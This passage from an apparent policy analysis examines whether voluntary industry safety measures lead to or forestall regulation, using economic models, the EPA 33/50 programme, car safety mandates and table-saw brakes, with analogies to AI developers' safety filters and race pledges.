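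Adoption can therefore mislead even a regulator who knows why firms do it and reasons perfectly. The leader's clean technology works even when the leader is imitating a low-cost firm, but adoption then conceals what the technology costs. In the five-developer case, a filter that one developer has run at its own expense for three years is better evidence of low cost than one it switched on two months before a committee hearing, especially if a mandate would hurt the other four developers for a decade.

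The model also assumes that the government knows how much more the rival would have to pay, which a real legislator usually has to guess. Urpelainen, in *Frontrunners and Laggards*, gives a reason to expect the guess to be too low. In his model, only companies with low costs install the new equipment, which would explain why the costs that companies report after a rule tend to be lower than the forecasts made before it. If so, early adopters' costs are a poor guide to what the measure would cost everybody else.

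A leader can gain from a mandate without having a cost advantage if the mandate keeps new competitors out. In Denicolò's second example, an established firm faces a possible entrant that must pay 0.10 to enter the market. Without a mandate, the entrant would earn 0.111 and so would enter. With a mandate that costs both firms 1/8 per unit, it would earn only 0.085 and so would stay out. The established firm would then earn 0.191 as a monopolist, instead of 0.111 with a competitor. If the clean technology costs 1/8 per unit, adopting it early to get the mandate is profitable when δ is above 0.73. If it costs 1/4, δ has to be above 3.71. Over a wide range between those values, only a firm with the lower cost would adopt early, so the government could trust early adoption as a signal of low cost.

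Regulators sometimes notice when a leading firm seeks an advantage through stricter rules. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. When the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that requiring every firm to match the most efficient one would reduce competition.

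### Adopting a measure to prevent a mandate

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) introduced the standard model of forestalling. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see this and decide whether to organize and lobby for a law. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the resulting law depends on how much each side spends.

Lobbying takes time and money, so citizens may settle for a voluntary measure weaker than the law they could win. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to the citizens and that winning it would cost them 30. They will accept any voluntary cut worth at least 70. The firms avoid the stricter law and save their own lobbying expenses. If organizing would cost the citizens more than 100, they are no threat and the firms do nothing. If organizing costs them very little, the firms may have to offer so much that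 they would rather fight the law.

Under certain conditions, both sides do better when voluntary cuts forestall a law than they would under the law. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about subsidizing citizens' groups, since firms facing a very well-organized public may give up on voluntary cuts. They also favor letting firms coordinate their cuts. Each firm would rather the others made the cuts, so firms acting separately forestall a law in fewer cases than firms acting together.

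Their evidence covers 17 toxic chemicals that they describe as unregulated at the time. American factories' releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, even after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. This supports the idea that firms adopt measures when they feel threatened. It does not show that the measures prevented new laws, because the study didn't test whether states with larger cuts later passed fewer of them.

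Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested that step more directly, although only in experiments. They asked voters, activists and government officials whether they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food. They then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. Some people read that all companies would take part, and others that only half would. The effort was either serious, with 70 percent recycled content, or modest, with 30 percent.

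Fairly modest efforts reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most of all when every company took part. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 percent if all companies made a modest effort, and 4 percent if all made a serious one. A serious effort by only some companies made little difference.

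If people think about AI in the same way, one developer with an excellent filter would hardly reduce the demand for a law, while five developers with mediocre filters might reduce it a great deal. The signalling model describes a single leader, whereas the forestalling model assumes that all firms are alike. Signalling may therefore be more likely while one firm is ahead, and forestalling more likely once the whole industry has joined in.

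The experimental evidence on forestalling is mixed. In two studies of corporate practices such as selling cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019), *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced a change, public support for a law requiring it could go up, though the effect depended on people's politics. Where self-regulation does forestall a law, it may only delay it. In the theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

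### Pledges in an AI race

The model by Han and colleagues, whose results favored penalties for broken pledges over penalties for all risky behavior, is specifically about AI development. Two teams race for a large prize. A team that takes safety precautions pays for them in every round and moves at speed 1. A careless team pays nothing and moves faster, for instance at speed 1.5, but may cause a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

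At that speed, the two teams do better overall by being careless if the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, each team is careful out of self-interest. In between, both would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to cut corners. Penalizing all carelessness helps in this middle range, but it also slows teams down when the risk is low, which the paper calls over-regulation.

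The alternative is to let each team choose whether to pledge. A pledge binds only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it is slowed down as a punishment. In much of the middle range of risk, the successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge if the other team also pledges, and punish the other team if it cheats. If the other team doesn't pledge, the strategy is to race carelessly, so a team that refuses to pledge doesn't get to race against a slow, careful opponent. When the risk is low, teams decline to pledge and race freely. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheating remains.

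The model counts only the teams' gains and losses, so it can rate careless racing as acceptable even at a 30 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster could also kill people outside the companies, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and leaving teams free to opt out would look much worse. The model also assumes that everybody knows what safety costs, and it doesn't include a legislature that could learn from the pledges. It supports enforceable pledges as a substitute for a blanket rule, but it can't show whether pledges would make such a rule more likely.

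### Hiding that a measure is cheap

A firm that can adopt a measure cheaply may prefer to keep quiet about it, because once the firm shows what it can do, the regulator may demand that much or more from then on. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

*The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) studies a firm that pays a tax on its pollution and must also meet a standard. The tax makes it worthwhile for the firm to cut pollution until the next cut would cost more than the tax it saves. If the firm does better than the standard, the regulator can therefore infer that its costs of cutting pollution are low, and can tighten the standard. A firm that expects this may do only what the standard requires, even though it then pays more tax.

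Swedish factories and power plants face a national tax on nitrogen oxides and negotiate emission standards locally. Ambec and Coria found that regulators revised the standards more often, and tightened them more, for firms that paid the tax than for exempt firms. We would expect this if regulators learn from what firms do, so firms have good reason to fear that cutting emissions will lead to stricter standards. The finding is not direct evidence that firms hide their costs, which is hard to observe.

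In Ambec and Coria's model, the regulator tightens the standard for the firm that revealed its costs. Unlike Denicolò's model, it has no competitor for a stricter rule to hurt. Puller's model includes both effects. A regulator announces a standard, firms invest in making compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard based on the results. A monopolist invests less, since success only brings a tougher standard. Firms with competitors have a reason to invest more, because a tougher standard hurts whichever firms have made less progress. A regulator that remains free to change the standard can get more innovation from these firms than one that committed to a standard in advance.

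It therefore matters whether competitors act together. Puller cites Yao, who showed that an industry deciding jointly on its research would do too little if the regulator did not know what the industry could achieve. Some analysts have accused American carmakers of stalling in this way over the emission standards of the 1970s. Maxwell and colleagues wanted firms to coordinate on voluntary cuts, but the same coordination could presumably let firms agree not to develop a measure at all.

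### What firms got for joining the 33/50 programme

The best-studied American case is the EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991. The agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, the same ones Maxwell and colleagues examined, from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. There was no penalty for refusing or for missing the target. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Those that joined cut their releases by 59 percent between 1990 and 1996, while companies that stayed out cut theirs by 43 percent.

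The gap does not show what the programme achieved, because companies that were going to clean up anyway may have been more likely to join. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tried to account for this using data on 319 manufacturers and 1,257 of their plants from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated what made a company join, then used the result to correct their estimates of how its pollution changed afterwards.

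A company that had recently faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies that inspectors had visited more often were also more likely to join, as were companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Selling directly to consumers made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that companies joined to win over green customers.

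Firms seem to have benefited from joining. By 1995, a participant's plants could expect about 37 percent fewer inspections than they would otherwise have had, and they were 44 percent less likely to face an enforcement action. The EPA had said officially that participants would get no such relief. Innes and Sam also estimate that joining cut pollution by more than 45 percent of participants' 1990 average, mostly in the first year, but that figure is disputed. An earlier study put the effect below 19 percent, and another argued that it disappeared after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms.

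These findings fit forestalling better than signalling, because the firms with the most to fear from regulators were the keenest to join. But participants gained gentler enforcement of existing laws. Innes and Sam's results on the Sierra Club suggest that some firms hoped to prevent new laws on the 17 chemicals, but the study did not examine whether the programme made such laws more or less likely.

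### Firms that adopt because they expect a mandate

If firms adopt measures because they feel threatened by a coming mandate, the mandate may be the cause of the adoption even though it comes later. A company that expects a law next year may install the required equipment this year, while suppliers still have time and prices are lower. Denicolò points to two American statutes, on appliance efficiency in 1987 and on air pollution in 1990, where firms went beyond the existing rules before Congress tightened them. The economists who documented this could not tell whether the firms were trying to influence the new standards or preparing for them. The 33/50 list has the same problem on a small scale, since two of its 17 chemicals were also due for elimination under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

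Reverse causation can make voluntary adoption appear to lead to mandates even when it helps prevent them. Suppose that ten industries face a strong threat of regulation and ten face a weak one. The ten under strong threat all adopt a voluntary measure, which lowers their chance of a mandate from 80 percent to 50 percent. The other ten do nothing, and their chance is 10 percent. Adoption prevents three mandates on average, but mandates are still five times as common in the industries that adopted the measure, so somebody who compares the two groups may conclude that adoption leads to mandates.

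The evidence that a firm's example led to a mandate is stronger if the firm adopted the measure well before anyone had seriously proposed requiring it, or if the rule closely follows that firm's design. Arco's case is fairly strong on both counts, since the company had its gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to build the standard around it, although Arco may have developed the gasoline because it saw stricter rules coming. DuPont's case is weaker. According to Puller, the company planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule, and some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation. But a schedule already existed, so stopping early could at most have brought the mandate forward.

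Lobbying records also help show whether a firm is trying to forestall a mandate, because such a firm should not be asking for one. But a firm that thinks some mandate is inevitable has good reason to ask for one that resembles what it already does. This may partly explain cases where AI developers lobby for laws that match their own practice.

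## Airbags, stability control and automatic braking in cars

Carmakers sold airbags, electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking before any law required them, and the US government later mandated all three. The stability control rule required little more than companies were already doing, but almost no car could meet the automatic braking rule when it was written, and carmakers have sued to block it.

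The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires the standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to be "practicable", meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The Act does not specify how many cars must already meet a standard for it to count as practicable. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), argue that Congress expected the agency to compel innovations that carmakers would not pursue themselves, and to treat cost as secondary. Their history of the agency explains why it mostly stopped compelling such innovations.

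### Airbags

In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts. NHTSA therefore wanted "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. These included airbags, which inflate when sensors detect a crash, and seat belts that closed around the passenger automatically. In 1972 the agency told carmakers to install passive restraints in all cars built from August 1975.

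Chrysler and other companies sued. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that NHTSA could require technology that was still under development, but it rejected most of the rule because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for the tests to be objective. The ruling left one interim option, a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Carmakers put it in their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. According to Mashaw and Harfst, safety advocates estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

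General Motors offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars from the 1974 to the 1976 model years. It sold only about 10,000 cars with them, then stopped offering them. Carmakers took this as evidence that the public did not want airbags, while safety advocates replied that the company had hardly tried to sell them. The program showed that a manufacturer could build airbags into ordinary cars and sell them, but not what airbags would cost if every car had them.

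In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, found that passive restraints were technologically feasible, but he suspended the requirement for them because he expected the public to resist it. His successor restored it the next year, with deadlines in the early 1980s. In budgets passed in 1978 and 1979, Congress barred NHTSA from spending money to enforce the requirement. The Reagan administration revoked it in 1981, when hardly anybody was still arguing that airbags could not be made to work.

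The revocation led to the Supreme Court's best-known decision on car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 NHTSA assumed that 60 percent of new cars would get airbags and the rest automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency concluded that the requirement might cost a billion dollars and save few lives.

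The Court held unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it never considered requiring airbags, which the existing standard already allowed and the agency itself had found effective. The Court reasoned that if NHTSA should not defer to an industry's failure to develop safer cars, it certainly could not drop a standard that current technology could meet just because the industry had chosen a design that didn't work.

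A working device can therefore make it harder for an agency to withdraw a mandate, because the agency has to explain why it is not requiring the device instead. But the ruling did not oblige NHTSA to require airbags, and it gives little help in securing a mandate where none exists yet.

In 1984 the Department of Transportation brought back the requirement for passive restraints, phasing it in from the 1987 model year. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met federal criteria, but too few did. Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. Many drivers found the belts annoying, and companies increasingly chose airbags.

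In 1991, Congress required front airbags for both driver and passenger. According to Mashaw and Harfst, the industry was already planning to put them in 90 percent of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year. The statute required them in 95 percent of new cars by the 1997 model year and in all new cars after that. NHTSA's administrator opposed the mandate as micromanagement by Congress.

The 1991 statute codified a practice that was only partly voluntary. Carmakers had chosen airbags over automatic belts, but the 1984 rule had already required them to install one or the other. Without that rule, airbags might have remained an option on expensive cars for much longer.

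During the 1990s, once most new cars had airbags, it became clear that passenger airbags were killing children in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. Most of these children were not wearing belts, or were infants in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the bag. NHTSA eventually attributed more than 290 deaths, including those of some adults, to airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most of the vehicles were from before the 1998 model year.

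The mandate's performance test contributed to the problem. A car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at up to 30 miles per hour, so the bag had to inflate very forcefully. General Motors had warned in the 1970s that an inflating bag could injure a child standing close to it. But a danger that killed a few hundred people across tens of millions of cars was unlikely to show up in the 10,000 cars with airbags the company had sold.

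NHTSA allowed less forceful airbags in 1997, and in 1998 Congress told the agency to require more advanced ones that would reduce the risk to children and small adults. The mandate still saved far more people than it killed. NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 2,473 lives in 2002. But companies had installed airbags in most new cars, and Congress had required them in the rest, before engineers and regulators had settled how forcefully airbags should inflate.

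### Why NHTSA turned to codifying rules

Mashaw and Harfst think courts and politicians taught NHTSA to stop forcing manufacturers to adopt new technology. Courts decided ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978, and NHTSA lost six. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a technology would work, but NHTSA was requiring these technologies because few cars had them. Companies could also sue as soon as NHTSA issued a rule, before attempts to comply could produce that evidence. In 1978 a court set aside much of a heavy-truck braking standard that depended on antilock brakes, which keep wheels from locking during hard braking.

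Courts were much more favorable to NHTSA when it ordered recalls. The agency could win by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles, even if no one could explain the failure or point to an accident. Congress strengthened the agency's recall powers in 1974, the same year it banned the starting device. The White House began to demand cost-benefit analyses of new safety standards, but not of recalls. Inside NHTSA, lawyers and economists gained influence while safety engineers lost it.

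From 1987 to 2002 NHTSA issued few rules with any measurable effect. Congress repeatedly ordered it to act, starting with the 1991 airbag statute, but never loosened the requirement that standards be practicable. NHTSA obeyed Congress without losing in court by issuing eight major rules between 2003 and 2013 that all largely required what companies were already doing, had promised to do or could easily do with existing technology. A carmaker could hardly persuade a judge that a rule was impracticable when most of its competitors already complied.

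A lock that prevents a driver from shifting out of park without pressing the brake went through nearly the whole sequence that Wildeford describes. In August 2006 carmakers agreed with NHTSA to install it. About a year and a half later Congress wrote the agreement into law. By then 80 percent of cars had the lock, and Congress expected 98 percent to have it before the law took effect in 2010.

Other rules required a bit more. A 2011 standard meant to keep people from being thrown out of side windows required many companies to install larger side airbags that stayed inflated longer. But NHTSA gave companies until September 2017 to comply fully, relaxed the final rule to suit existing designs, and exempted convertibles after what Mashaw and Harfst suggest was a threat to sue.

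They also looked at 18 technologies that NHTSA linked to its standards and credited with saving lives in passenger cars. Companies had introduced all 18 before the agency required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the mandate took effect. (Nine of those 14 came from the agency's first set of standards, which Congress had told it to base on existing ones.)

This list includes only technologies that NHTSA regulated, so it doesn't show that a widely adopted technology will probably become mandatory. Antilock brakes, for example, were becoming common on passenger cars in 1991, when Congress asked the agency to consider requiring them, but it never issued a separate rule doing so. To estimate how often adoption leads to a mandate, we would need to follow every technology that carmakers adopted, including those regulators never required.

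Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes part of this history. He accepts that the average number of rules NHTSA issued each year fell from 49 to 19 after its first decade. But he argues that the agency kept issuing a substantial number of rules despite its losses in court, and that those losses did not increase recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of what they accomplished. By NHTSA's accounting, about 98 percent of the cost that safety standards had added to a 2001 car came from standards in force by 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them.

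That is good evidence that the agency stopped issuing ambitious rules for a long time. It is weaker evidence that the courts were responsible, since the White House and powerful members of Congress were also discouraging new rules. Mashaw and Harfst themselves think the pressure from all sides was more than enough to produce the same result.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is moving. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to turn it back the way the driver is steering. In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to issue rules to reduce rollovers, and the agency proposed a standard on stability control in September 2006. It issued the final rule only seven months later.

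The speed is easier to understand given how little the rule required. Carmakers had installed stability control in 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by the 2011 model year. NHTSA took its definition of the technology from an engineering society and based its performance test on systems already in use. Ninety-eight percent of existing systems met the requirements. The average cost per vehicle was $58. Most commenters supported the proposal.

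NHTSA estimated that stability control in every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. But companies were going to install it in 71 percent of vehicles anyway, so the agency credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives, roughly the share that came from equipping the other 29 percent.

Mashaw and Harfst doubt even the smaller figure. NHTSA could count that many lives saved every year only by assuming that adoption would have stayed at 71 percent permanently without the rule. Ford had already announced that it would put stability control in all its vehicles, and other companies would have faced lawsuits for leaving out an inexpensive safety device that most competitors included. Mashaw and Harfst extend the trend and conclude that the industry would probably have reached full adoption on its own between 2012 and 2015.

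If they are right, the rule's benefit was a one-time gain from reaching full adoption sooner. We can roughly estimate its size by assuming adoption would have risen in a straight line from 29 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2011, and then to 100 percent in 2015, the latest date in their range.

| Model year | Required by the rule | Without the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
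| 2010 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 24 points |
| 2012 | 100% | 78% | 22 points |
| 2013 | 100% | 86% | 14 points |
| 2014 | 100% | 93% | 7 points |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | None |

The differences add up to 80 percentage points, so the rule added stability control to the equivalent of about four-fifths of one year's production. Stability control would save an estimated 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year if every vehicle on the road had it, and equipping one year's production would save about that many over the vehicles' working lives. Four-fifths of that is roughly 4,200 to 7,700 lives in total, or about three years of the annual benefit that NHTSA credited to the rule, rather than a benefit that recurs every year. If the industry had reached full adoption in 2012 without the rule, the gain would have been less than half as large.

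This calculation may still understate the mandate's effect. Carmakers made their plans for 2011 after Congress had told NHTSA to act on rollovers, so the coming mandate may have caused part of the rise to 71 percent. It is hard to know how much, because the companies' detailed plans are trade secrets and NHTSA would not release them to Mashaw and Harfst.

Requiring safety features can also help people who buy cheaper cars. Carmakers tend to introduce these features on luxury models first and add them to other models slowly. A mandate makes the last companies adopt them and include them in even the cheapest models, even if most of the industry would do so without one.

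Mashaw and Harfst worry more about technologies that companies are slow to adopt. If the agency waits until most of the industry has adopted a device, people die in the meantime. Their main example is airbags. The 1972 rule would have put passive restraints in every new car from 1975, but the airbag mandate didn't take full effect until more than 20 years later. By 2002, airbags were saving nearly 2,500 people a year, even though many older cars still had none.

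Nobody knows exactly how many lives an earlier airbag mandate would have saved. Carmakers might have met the 1972 rule with automatic belts that people detached, and 1970s airbags might have killed more children than later ones did. Even so, the delay very likely led to more than a few deaths. A regulator that requires only what companies already do will rarely demand something impossible, but it lets the industry decide when the public gets safer products.

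### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to make it standard on nearly all their US vehicles by 2022. NHTSA, which had helped negotiate the pledge, said it would make the technology standard three years sooner than regulation could. By the end of 2023, all 20 had equipped at least 95 percent of their vehicles with it, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026), a translated Reuters report.

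The pledge set a low performance standard. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both tests. A car with a qualifying system could therefore still hit the car in front. Critics said that without regulation nobody could be sure the systems worked well.

If the pledge delayed a mandate at all, it did not delay it for long. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles and to choose a minimum level of performance for it.

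NHTSA based its stability control rule on what existing systems did, but it did not do the same for automatic braking. Its rule of May 2024 required a car to avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also come on when a crash with another vehicle is imminent at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour, although the track tests do not go that high. Most carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year.

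The difference between the pledge and the rule is larger than it looks from the speeds alone. With the same braking force, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so stopping from 62 miles per hour takes about six times the distance it takes from 25. The system has to recognize an obstacle from much farther away, and with enough certainty to brake hard while there is still room to stop.

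### Whether the braking standard is practicable

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports car company. NHTSA (2024) made some technical corrections that November but kept the main requirements. It acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing, but argued that a standard can be practicable even if no single car on the market meets every part of it, because the 1966 Act lets the agency require carmakers to improve existing technology and develop new technology.

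NHTSA relied on two kinds of test results. In its own tests of 2023 models, one car avoided hitting the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario. That car cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The agency also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers. In those tests, cars approached a stationary vehicle at 43.5 miles per hour, and the share that avoided hitting it on every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. NHTSA took this as a sign that the industry could comply by 2029.

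The Alliance pointed out that the one successful car had not avoided contact on every run of the hardest test. No car in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements for both vehicles and pedestrians. Stopping from 62 miles per hour takes about twice the distance of stopping from 43.5, the speed in the Institute's results, so a car that always stops in the Institute's test may still fail at 62.

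The carmakers also objected to the requirement that a car succeed on every run. They suggested passing a car that avoided contact on, for example, five runs out of seven. If a system avoids contact 95 percent of the time and the runs are independent, it will fail a single-run test one time in 20, but a five-out-of-seven test fewer than one time in 250. Since a manufacturer has to certify that every car it sells complies, the choice of rule could determine whether it can sell a model.

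Variation in when the brakes come on makes this harder. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles, at speeds of 10 to 25 miles per hour, in which the timing varied by at least 0.15 seconds. In 0.15 seconds, a car travels about 5 feet at 25 miles per hour and nearly 14 feet at 62. NHTSA replied that manufacturers are responsible for making their cars consistent. The rule does not specify when a car must start braking, so a company can leave a margin by braking earlier.

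But a car that brakes earlier will also brake more often when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle or slow down anyway. The rule includes two track tests for false activation, but these cannot reproduce every situation that could cause a system to brake wrongly on real roads. The head of the Alliance says that without substantial changes the standard will make cars brake unpredictably, and that companies may stop selling some models in the United States. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a system can be this sensitive and still avoid braking when nothing is wrong, and one car's success in a collision test is little evidence either way.

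The Alliance sued on January 17, 2025, and argues that carmakers cannot realistically meet the standard with available technology. A new administration took office three days later, and in February the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold so that the Department of Transportation could review the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that NHTSA first said in September 2025 that it planned to give carmakers two more years. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal.

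NHTSA announced the proposal on November 24, 2026. It would move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 and give small ones until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published. NHTSA is also asking for data on whether the standard is practicable and how often cars brake for no reason, so it may weaken the requirements as well as postpone them.

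The agency now interprets the evidence almost the opposite way from how it did in 2024. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests of 2025 models showed that cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. In its notice, the agency refers to "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" on time, as quoted in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* in the trucking magazine Land Line. The agency is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them.

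These findings do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because cars can improve quickly in a test at 43.5 miles per hour in good light and still do badly at 62 miles per hour or in the dark. The weakest part of the argument for the 2024 rule was always its reliance on the improvement continuing into harder conditions. As with carbon capture at Boundary Dam, a new administration was less confident than the last that companies would close the remaining gap.

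But slow progress is only weak evidence that carmakers can't meet the standard. They have known since early 2025 that the government might delay or relax the rule, which gives them less reason to spend money on meeting it. A company suing to show that nobody can comply would also weaken its case by selling a car that does. A firm deadline might not have improved the 2025 models much, since companies design cars years in advance, but it might have improved later ones.

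Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer and safety organizations and insurers, notes that the original deadline gave companies more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The group finds it remarkable that the industry could not meet the requirements in the remaining three years. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

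The five years are a reasonable argument that carmakers can meet the 2024 standard, but the 90 percent is not. It shows only that nearly every carmaker can install a system that brakes automatically. To judge whether they can meet the standard, we would need to know how many of those systems avoid a collision at 62 miles per hour, or stop for a pedestrian at night. Adoption shows only that companies can reach the level of performance they have already deployed. If all five AI developers ran misuse filters, a legislature could safely conclude that all five can match the weakest filter in use, but not that they can all match the best one or build one that no expert could get past.

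## Table saws that stop on contact with skin

Since 2004, SawStop has sold table saws that stop when they touch skin. Its founders asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require similar protection on every table saw. CPSC proposed a rule in 2017, revised it in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. It had to decide how much to conclude from one company's example, whereas nearly every carmaker was already selling some form of automatic braking when NHTSA wrote its rule.

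### How the brake works

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, began working on a way to stop the blade before it could do serious harm. His saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a brake that jams a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds and drops below the table. Gass tested the system on hot dogs and then on his own finger, and needed only a band-aid, according to *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017). Each stop uses up the brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade, so it costs the owner roughly $125 to $185.

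Gass spent several years trying and failing to license the system to established toolmakers. He and two colleagues then founded SawStop and began selling saws in November 2004. They had petitioned CPSC for a mandate in April 2003, a year and a half before the first sale, so sales did not prompt the request. But the sales later provided much of the evidence for a mandate.

### From the petition to the 2023 proposal

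CPSC took until October 2011 to publish its first formal notice, which asked whether table saws posed an unreasonable risk. Adler, who supported a rule, attributes part of the delay to changes in the Commission's membership and the loss of a quorum. In 2017 the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose a limit on how deeply a saw could cut. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) proposed a maximum of 3.5 millimeters, measured on a test probe that stood in for a finger and met the blade at 1 meter per second. The agency estimated that the limit would address 54,800 injuries a year and bring net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion.

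The commissioners approved a revised proposal 3–1 in October 2023. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated that about 49,000 people a year needed medical treatment for blade injuries, about 9 percent of which were amputations. CPSC valued the total harm at $3.97 billion a year, of which 69 percent was pain and suffering and the rest was medical costs and lost work.

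The agency estimated costs and benefits separately for portable bench saws, larger contractor saws and heavy cabinet saws. The benefits below assume that the brake prevents 90 percent of the harm. The costs include replacement parts and the loss to people who no longer buy a saw.

| Type of saw | Benefit per saw | Cost per saw | Expected fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338–$1,210 | 19–57% |
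| Contractor | $5,175 | $531–$1,376 | 12–30% |
| Cabinet | $11,579 | $576–$1,276 | 7–16% |

CPSC put the total cost at $208 million to $400 million a year and the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. It calculated the net benefit as if the brake prevented all of the harm, although it said it was assuming 90 percent. At 90 percent, the net benefit is still large, at about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

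A bigger uncertainty is whether ordinary blade guards already prevent many of the injuries. Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has required an improved guard that users can take off in sections. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without the new guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone. The Power Tool Institute, which represents the main manufacturers, took the study as proof that the voluntary standard was working. If the standard was working, a brake would add much less benefit, and CPSC conceded that the rule's costs might then slightly exceed its benefits.

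But emergency rooms treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021, and by then most saws in use had the new guards. If the guards cut the risk sevenfold, putting them on even half of all saws should have reduced injuries per saw by over 40 percent. Injuries per saw fell by about 14 percent, which could be chance. Users often remove the guards, sometimes because a cut requires it. CPSC had the stronger argument, although it did not know whether people were using their saws more.

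### Whether other saws could have the brake

Few people disputed that the brake worked on SawStop's own saws. In 11 test runs on its portable jobsite saw, the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters deep. SawStop gave CPSC data on more than 7,000 real stops, none of which involved a severe injury.

The technical objections were mostly about false stops and small saws. Wet wood and metals such as aluminum conduct electricity, so they can set off the brake when nobody is in danger. SawStop's saws have a bypass mode for cutting these materials, but it leaves the user unprotected. SawStop estimated from sales of replacement cartridges that a saw's brake went off about once in nine years of use, including any false stops. Most owners can tolerate that rate, but a contractor who cuts damp lumber every day might set off the brake more often.

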